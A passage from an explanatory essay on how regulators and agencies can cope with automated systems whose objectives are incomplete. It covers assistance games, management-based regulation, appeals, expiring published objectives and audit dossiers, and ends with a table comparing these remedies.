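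People may also mislead the machine to get a better result for themselves. Fickinger and colleagues adapt a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to the case where people care little about what happens while the machine is learning and much more about what it does afterwards. They show that a method that doesn't involve chance can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person choose. A second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), describes a way round this that works when people earn enough of their reward through their own actions, because misleading the machine then reduces that reward. This would not help a housing office much, since an applicant gains nothing from filling in a form except the chance of a home.

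*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which objective a person has, but not about whether she has one at all. If Raz is right that some values are incommensurable, there is no exchange rate between them for the machine to learn.

### Requiring firms to manage their own risks

A regulator that cannot write a good objective can instead use management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan for their own risks and keep the plan up to date. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that this approach suits AI, which has too many uses and changes too fast for regulators to specify the right method or result in advance. They compare fixed rules to roadside guardrails and management-based regulation to a dog's leash, because it works only with continued human oversight.

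Under this proposal, a firm would document what its system is for and how it might fail, try to make it fail before release, and watch for harm afterwards. The regulator or an outside auditor could inspect the plan, and would also ask whether the firm's aims match the regulator's and whether the system's objective reflects the firm's aims. For example, a social media company might want to protect teenagers while its algorithm maximises the time they spend watching.

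Coglianese and Crum suggest that a review might have prevented a self-driving car from killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to work out what she was, and the backup driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. An outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. This is speculation about one case, and a reviewer could also have missed the problem.

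Evidence from other industries is better. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared American manufacturing plants and found that those subject to state planning laws cut their toxic releases more than other plants and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Crum cite a fall in foodborne illness after similar rules for food producers. The pollution data need care because plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

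The main objection to management-based regulation is that firms may write plans without becoming any safer. Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may "go through the motions" and conclude that regulators must audit them. But an auditor needs some way to tell a useful plan from a useless one. Researchers could judge the planning laws by the weight of chemicals released, but no comparable total exists for the harms of a general-purpose AI model. Regulators turn to management-based regulation when they cannot measure the result well enough to set a performance standard, so the rules may be hardest to evaluate where regulators most need them.

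### Appeals and their blind spots

People who receive a wrong decision often know something that the software's designers do not. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue that agencies should design automated systems from the start so that people can contest the decisions. They drew on a January 2024 workshop where officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates discussed how people could challenge automated government decisions.

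An agency would tell the public before adopting a system, and tell each person when software had contributed to a decision about them. It would keep every version of the software so that it could reproduce a result when someone appealed. It would also remain able to stop using the system, however much it had spent on it. The most important recommendation for an incomplete objective is that the software's criteria must not replace the legal ones. If the law entitles patients to medically necessary treatment, a patient must be able to present evidence of necessity that the software did not use.

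Landau and colleagues recommend monitoring appeals, since a high rate may point to a fault in the system. A low rate is harder to interpret. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 500 people who can afford a lawyer and 500 who cannot. If 30 per cent of the first group appeal but only 5 per cent of the second, the agency will receive 150 appeals from the first and 25 from the second, and may conclude that its software treats the poor better. Landau and colleagues note that legal costs, paperwork and time away from work make it especially hard for low-income people to contest decisions. People who wrongly receive a benefit rarely appeal. Appeals are therefore a poor substitute for random checks, though they can correct individual cases, which random checks usually do not.

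### Published objectives with an expiry date

Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, consider laws that contain a learning algorithm, such as a pollution limit that adjusts as firms change their behaviour. Like Levy and colleagues, they value an explicit objective because the public can inspect it. The algorithm could also adapt without a new legislative vote, but this could let a coalition that lost power long ago keep governing through the objective it set.

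They suggest auditing the algorithm regularly for bias, letting the law lapse if the algorithm fails, and adding "tripwires" against abuses of power. An expiry date, such as the one on the OPTN's emergency lung weights, also forces someone to take responsibility for renewing the rule. But frequent review makes rules harder to plan around and gives organised groups more chances to press for changes in their favour.

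Caputo proposes a way to apply such scrutiny across the American government, where agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each important system, recording its purpose, data, test results, known faults, changes and the officials responsible. Anyone challenging a decision in court could use the dossier to look for mistakes.

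Agencies would also have to announce any update that materially changed how a system decides. Suppose an update leaves the approval rate for disability benefits unchanged but shifts the emphasis from work history to medical evidence. Caputo would count this as material because claimants would need different evidence.

Judges cannot easily assess a complex model, so Caputo wants them to ask whether the agency had it properly audited. If it did, they would presume the technical part of the decision was reasonable unless a challenger identified a specific flaw. The human reviewers would also face checks, since an official who approves the software's recommendations faster than anyone could read them, or never rejects one, is probably not reviewing them.

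Caputo concedes that his proposal adds procedure to a government that already has too much. By his account, it took three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number in the American standard for fine particles. He argues that one audit can cover many decisions, but he accepts that the proposal fails if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems. Nobody yet knows whether it will grow that fast. The audit itself could also become a target, with agencies learning to produce dossiers that look good even when the systems are bad.

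He also warns of "value laundering", in which officials present a political choice as a technical result. To prevent it, an agency would have to explain how it chose the weights and the error rates it tolerates. The public could then see that these were choices, but an auditor would have no technical test of whether they were right.

### What each remedy can repair

| Remedy | Wrong measure | Gaming | Wrong weights | Changed circumstances |
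|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several measures and audits | Strong, if errors are independent | Strong, if tests are unpredictable | None | Helps if audits continue |
| Satisfactory levels and limits on change | Reduces the damage | Weakens the incentive | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage |
| Uncertain objectives | Helps in unfamiliar cases | Weak, since people can mislead the software | Can infer only what the evidence reveals | Prompts caution or a question |
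| Management-based regulation | Helps if the firm looks for faults | Weak without outside audits | None | Strong, if the firm updates its plan |
| Appeals | Corrects individual cases | Weak | Reveals objections | Gives a late warning |
| Published objectives and scheduled review | Allows correction | Allows correction | Lets an authority change them | Strong, if reviews are frequent |

A council could use all of these remedies and still not know whether to house a family of four who had waited two years or a single man who had waited nine. Better measurement would confirm household sizes and waiting times, but not how much weight to give each. If the council asked only for a satisfactory choice, both applicants might qualify, and it would need a lottery or an official to decide between them. If its software were designed to request the weights when they were uncertain, the family and the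 man would give different answers, and someone would have to decide whose answer counted. The rejected applicant could appeal, but a tribunal could reverse the decision only by preferring different weights, and it would have no better evidence for them than the council had for its own.
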